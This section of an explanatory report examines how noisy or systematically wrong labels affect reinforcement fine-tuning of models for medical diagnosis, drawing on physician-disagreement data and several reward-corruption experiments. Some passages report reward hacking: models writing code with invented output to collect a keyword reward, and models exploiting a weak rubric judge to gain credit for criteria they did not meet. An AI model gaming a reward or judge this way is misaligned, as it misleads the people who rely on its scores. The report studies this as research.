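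Disagreement was much more common than clear errors. On average, any two physicians' choices overlapped by about 50% before they saw the official answer and about 75% afterwards. The official answer may have reminded some of them of a relevant fact, while others may have deferred to it. Part of the disagreement probably reflects gaps in knowledge, because the physicians answered questions from many specialties and nobody had told them to look anything up.

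Individual physicians rarely selected more than one option, averaging 1.07 on the questions left after the researchers removed those with missing information or wrong labels. A dataset built by asking one physician per question would therefore look unambiguous and hide most of the disagreement among physicians.

### Scoring lists against several valid answers

Taveekitworachai and colleagues used these annotations to find out how often a list fails only because the benchmark accepts a single answer. For 1,149 MedQA questions, they compared the ranked lists from the model they had trained with the judge reward against all the answers the experts considered valid.

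| Result | Lists | Share of 1,149 |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the official answer | 233 | 20.3% |
| Contains only a different valid answer | 43 | 3.7% |
| Contains at least one valid answer | 276 | 24.0% |

Of the 233 lists that contained the official answer, 133 contained every valid answer. These 133 include all 78 lists for questions with only one valid answer. Of the 155 lists for questions with several valid answers, 55 (35%) were complete.

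The percentages are low because the scoring required an exact match. The physicians also chose only among the four exam options, so a good diagnosis that the exam's writers did not offer still counts as wrong.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues conclude that the model may be able to produce valid answers but fail to pick the one the benchmark marks as correct. The 43 lists fit this explanation, but wrong options in medical exams are usually plausible diseases, so a list of four or five items will sometimes include one of them by chance. A fair test would also count how often the lists contained options that no physician accepted.

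In training, all 43 lists would have scored 0. They make up about one in twenty of the lists that the official answer rejects.

### The label as a noisy scorer

One can treat a label as a scorer that sometimes makes mistakes. Call a response good if a careful panel with all the relevant information would accept it, and bad otherwise. Let *f* be the false-negative rate, the probability that a good response scores 0, and let *g* be the false-positive rate, the probability that a bad response scores 1. The expected rewards are

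E[r | good] = 1 − f

E[r | bad] = g

and the difference between them is 1 − f − g. With a perfect label, this is 1. With f = 0.3 and g = 0.1, it is 0.6, so good responses still earn more on average, but by a smaller margin.

Suppose a noisy reward marks a good response as bad with probability f and a bad response as good with probability g. A policy that gives good responses with probability s then has an expected reward of g + (1 − f − g)s. This rises with s as long as f + g is below 1, so the policy that is best under the noisy reward is also best under a perfect one. The result requires f to be the same for all good responses and g to be the same for all bad ones.

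Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how this affects GRPO. They define J as 1 − f − g, which statisticians call Youden's index. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, the average advantage of good responses minus that of bad ones is J/σ. Their model predicts that accuracy rises when J is positive, drifts when it is zero and falls when it is negative. They confirmed the change of direction by using deliberately corrupted rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python.

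The division by σ makes false positives more harmful than false negatives when good responses are rare. If 5% of responses are good, the difference in advantage is 77% of its value under a perfect reward when f = 0.4 and g = 0, but only 26% when f = 0 and g = 0.4, although J is 0.6 in both cases. In the second case, undeserved rewards far outnumber deserved ones and increase σ. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports the same tendency in experiments by Rad and colleagues. At J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise.

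### When the errors favour one answer

The errors of a fixed label are usually not independent. Suppose pneumonia and heart failure are both valid diagnoses for a patient whose label is pneumonia. Every time the patient appears in training, the false-negative rate is 0 for pneumonia and 1 for heart failure. More training on this patient will never teach the model that heart failure is also correct, even though the average rate of 0.5 looks tolerable by the formula above.

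*Systematic* errors like this can change which list is best. The table gives an example with many similar patients, each with one disease. With independent errors, f is 0.3 and g is 0.1. With systematic errors, the hospital records pneumonia for 60% of its heart failure patients and labels everyone else correctly. The last two columns show the expected reward for naming only the diagnosis in that row.

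| Diagnosis | Patients who have it | Reward with independent errors | Reward with systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Pneumonia | 30% | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| COPD flare-up | 20% | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Independent errors bring the rewards closer together but leave their order unchanged. Systematic errors can change the order, and here they give pneumonia the highest reward as the first item. If a model learned to write pneumonia, heart failure and COPD in that order, its true MRR would be 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the correct order. More records from the same hospital would not help, because the model would only learn the hospital's habit more precisely.

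Reciprocal rank is highest on average when labels are listed from most to least probable, so a model that maximises it orders diagnoses by how often annotators choose them. SFT learns these same frequencies at its optimum.

Even perfectly accurate records would not always give the most useful order. A blood clot in the lung may be the cause in only 5% of patients like this one, but it can kill quickly, so a doctor might want to rule it out before treating a likelier disease. Because the label records only what the patient had, a reward based on it would put the clot near the bottom of the list.

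### Experiments with random errors

Recent experiments support the distinction between independent and systematic errors, although almost none involve medicine or ranked lists. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short programs and corrupted the results of the tests that supplied the reward. In one version, they inverted the results for a whole group of samples with probability p. This reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is multiplied by 1 − 2p, which matches the formula for f = g = p.

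Without noise, the model scored 89.0% on new problems, a score based mainly on the share of tests its programs passed. The average stayed within one percentage point of that at every noise rate up to 20%, was two points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40%. The estimates are uncertain enough that the true drop at 20% could be nearly three points.

Errors in individual samples did more damage than errors in whole groups. Inverting 10% of the samples lowered the model's best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, while inverting 10% of the groups lowered it only to 89.1%. A plausible reason is that inverting 10% of the groups leaves the rest entirely correct, while inverting 10% of the samples puts at least one error in more than half of all groups of eight.

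Other models have tolerated random errors less well. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a Qwen model trained with inverted rewards for 40% of the questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without noise. In the same study, a Llama model collapsed when rewards were inverted for 30% of the questions, although J was still 0.4.

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so over several passes the correct results outnumbered the inverted ones. A wrong label in a dataset, however, is wrong on every pass. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about training on a dataset with 20% wrong labels.

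### Experiments with errors that repeat

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied labels that stay wrong. Earlier work had reported that a model learned mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang re-examined that dataset and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. In 9% of the data, the original reference listed only some of a problem's valid answers.

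A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on wrong answers, with the correct ones filtered out, scored 9 percentage points lower on a standard test than a model trained on correct labels. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Averaged over several tests, the drop in score grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

The wrong labels in this experiment were mistakes the same model had made before, so the reward reinforced errors it already tended to make. Methods that correct for noise by adjusting the advantages did not help, because they assume independent errors. At 50% wrong labels, even the best of these methods scored more than three points below training on correct data.

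Zhu and Kang also tested errors made by people, using a dataset of questions with matching database queries. They checked 600 examples by hand and corrected 372 (62%). Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. Of these experiments, this one is closest to a medical dataset with faulty labels, because the errors were natural and differed from question to question.

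In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built systematic errors into the reward for an arithmetic task. One reward accepted any response containing "Certainly", and another accepted any containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with a correct reward, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error.

Responses that began with the rewarded word "Certainly" usually continued with correct arithmetic, so accuracy stopped improving but did not collapse. Responses with the rewarded word "python" contained code followed by an invented output, and training reinforced this pattern along with the word.

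The reward's overall error rate did not predict how much it harmed the model's accuracy. A reward that accepted wrong sums close to the true value made accuracy level off early. When Egashira and colleagues accepted such sums only on one side of the true value, the reward made fewer errors at the start of training, but the model's final accuracy was worse.

Systematic false negatives, by contrast, mostly slowed the models' learning. In an extreme case, the reward marked every correct answer written in English as wrong. The Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese and then improved as usual.

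That result is less reassuring for diagnosis. The model could switch from English to Chinese without making its answers less correct, but if a dataset rejects heart failure for a patient who has it, the model can earn the reward only by naming another disease. Egashira and colleagues also point out that a model cannot learn anything useful in a subject where the reward rejects every answer.

Commonly used rewards also make systematic errors. In *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026), an exact-match reward never accepted a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem, but it rejected correct answers much more often in some languages than in others because of how each model formatted its answers. *TinyV* (2025) examined responses that a widely used checking program had rejected and found that, for problems from one source, over half were correct. The most common causes of such errors were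 differences in language, format or notation.

Some natural errors are fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models with software tests that were too lenient but still favoured correct programs overall. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow during training, as Rad and colleagues predicted for a positive J. But nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated in a few tasks. Similarly, a medical dataset could have good labels on average and still teach the wrong order for one disease.

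Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies that the outcome depends less on how often a reward is wrong than on whether the model can learn to produce the responses that the reward wrongly accepts. But the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### OpenAI's advice to use tasks on which experts agree

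OpenAI's guide suggests that, before training, developers have several experts attempt the task independently, using only the instructions and information the model will receive. If the experts disagree, the task may be too ambiguous, and the developer should revise it. The guide nevertheless names medical diagnosis, based on a patient's history and diagnostic guidelines, as a good use of reinforcement fine-tuning.

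The advice makes sense for a reward that accepts one answer. If experts agree, the label is less likely to record one person's preference or depend on information the model lacks. But agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, since experts can share an outdated belief.

Giving each question a single fixed label is also hard in medicine. By Saab and colleagues' measure, physicians often disagreed even on exam questions written to have one best answer, and hospital records are usually messier. A developer could drop the disputed questions, but doctors most need a list of alternatives in those cases, so the model would learn to rank diagnoses mainly from the cases where a ranking is least useful.

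Changing the question can work better, because doctors who disagree about the most likely cause of breathlessness may still agree on which five diseases to consider, or on which one to rule out first. A dataset built on such questions needs richer answers than a single label.

### Sets of valid answers

The simplest extension is to record every valid answer and reward a list for how many it contains, as Puri and colleagues did when training on sets of diagnoses. This suits questions with several correct answers, such as which test to order, but the reward does not depend on how the list is ranked.

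A set of accepted answers is misleading when the case lacks the information needed to choose between them. If a dataset accepts both appendicitis and a kidney stone for the same patient, a model trained to state its confidence would learn to give each close to 100%, although the patient probably has only one of them. Its confidence would then measure whether a diagnosis is plausible rather than whether the patient has it.

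The annotation takes a lot of physicians' time. Saab and colleagues' physicians took 255 seconds per question on average. At that pace, three opinions on each of the 14,382 open-ended training questions in the medical comparison would take about 3,060 hours. More annotators would also add diagnoses to the set, and somebody must decide whether one vote out of ten makes a diagnosis valid.

A language model could propose the valid answers more cheaply. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro this way to clean their mathematics problems. They only wanted to remove correct answers from a set of wrong ones, so a wrong proposal led them to discard at most one problem. If the proposals were used in a reward, the same mistake would train the model to give a wrong answer.

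### Distributions of expert opinion

A developer can keep all the votes instead of a single label. If two of five doctors choose heart failure, two choose pneumonia and one chooses COPD, the reward for a list could be the reciprocal rank of each doctor's choice, averaged over the five doctors. A list that ranks heart failure first, pneumonia second and COPD third would earn (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3)/5 ≈ 0.67.

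On average, this reward equals the reward from picking one doctor's label at random, so the best list does not change. The benefit is that every patient now comes with alternatives, so heart failure earns partial credit each time instead of full credit for one patient and none for a nearly identical one. SFT can also use these shares as soft labels.

Shares estimated from small panels are unreliable. With five doctors, the standard error of a 40% share is 22 percentage points, so which of two diagnoses ranks higher is often due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 96 doctors per question.

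Doctors who have seen the official answer agree more, so votes collected afterwards would partly reproduce the original label. Even a large panel's votes measure only how popular each answer is, so if most doctors overlook heart failure in patients like this one, a model trained on the vote shares will learn to do the same.

### Rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good answer, which a judge checks one by one. A rubric for the breathless patient could give three points for naming both heart failure and pneumonia among the first three items, give two points for including a blood clot because it is dangerous, and subtract points for any disease that the findings rule out. Such criteria can describe what makes a list useful, which a label or a vote cannot do.

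Rubrics need a reliable judge, and some studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey lacked one. Measured against a panel of stronger models, one weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. If these errors were independent, J would be 0.83 and training should work well. In practice, models learned to exploit the judge, and the share of newly credited criteria that responses did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65% during training.

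This trend did not appear with a stronger judge, but judges who did not see the rubric still preferred the original model's responses to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. A better judge cannot fix this problem because the rubric left out things that make a response good.

Rubrics don't remove the need for expert answers. In another study in the survey, rubrics written with a reference answer led to a score of 35.9 on a health benchmark, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without one. An expert probably also needs more time to write separate criteria for each patient than to choose a diagnosis.

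### Checking only the suspicious labels

Correcting a wrong label takes effort in all of these formats, but a model can help find the questions worth checking. Saab and colleagues tested a Med-Gemini model that matched the official answers on 91.1% of the MedQA questions, and its errors were disproportionately common on questions that physicians considered faulty. Before seeing the official answers, physicians also agreed less on the questions the model got wrong, with their choices overlapping by 36% on those questions and 51% on the rest.

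Three physicians would need about 24 hours of working time to review the roughly 113 questions where the model's answer differs from the label, compared with about 270 hours for the whole test set. But this shorter review would miss any wrong label that matches the model's answer. Zhu and Kang's experiment used such labels, copied from the model's own mistakes, and training on them did lasting harm. A developer should therefore also check a random sample of the labels that match the model's answers.
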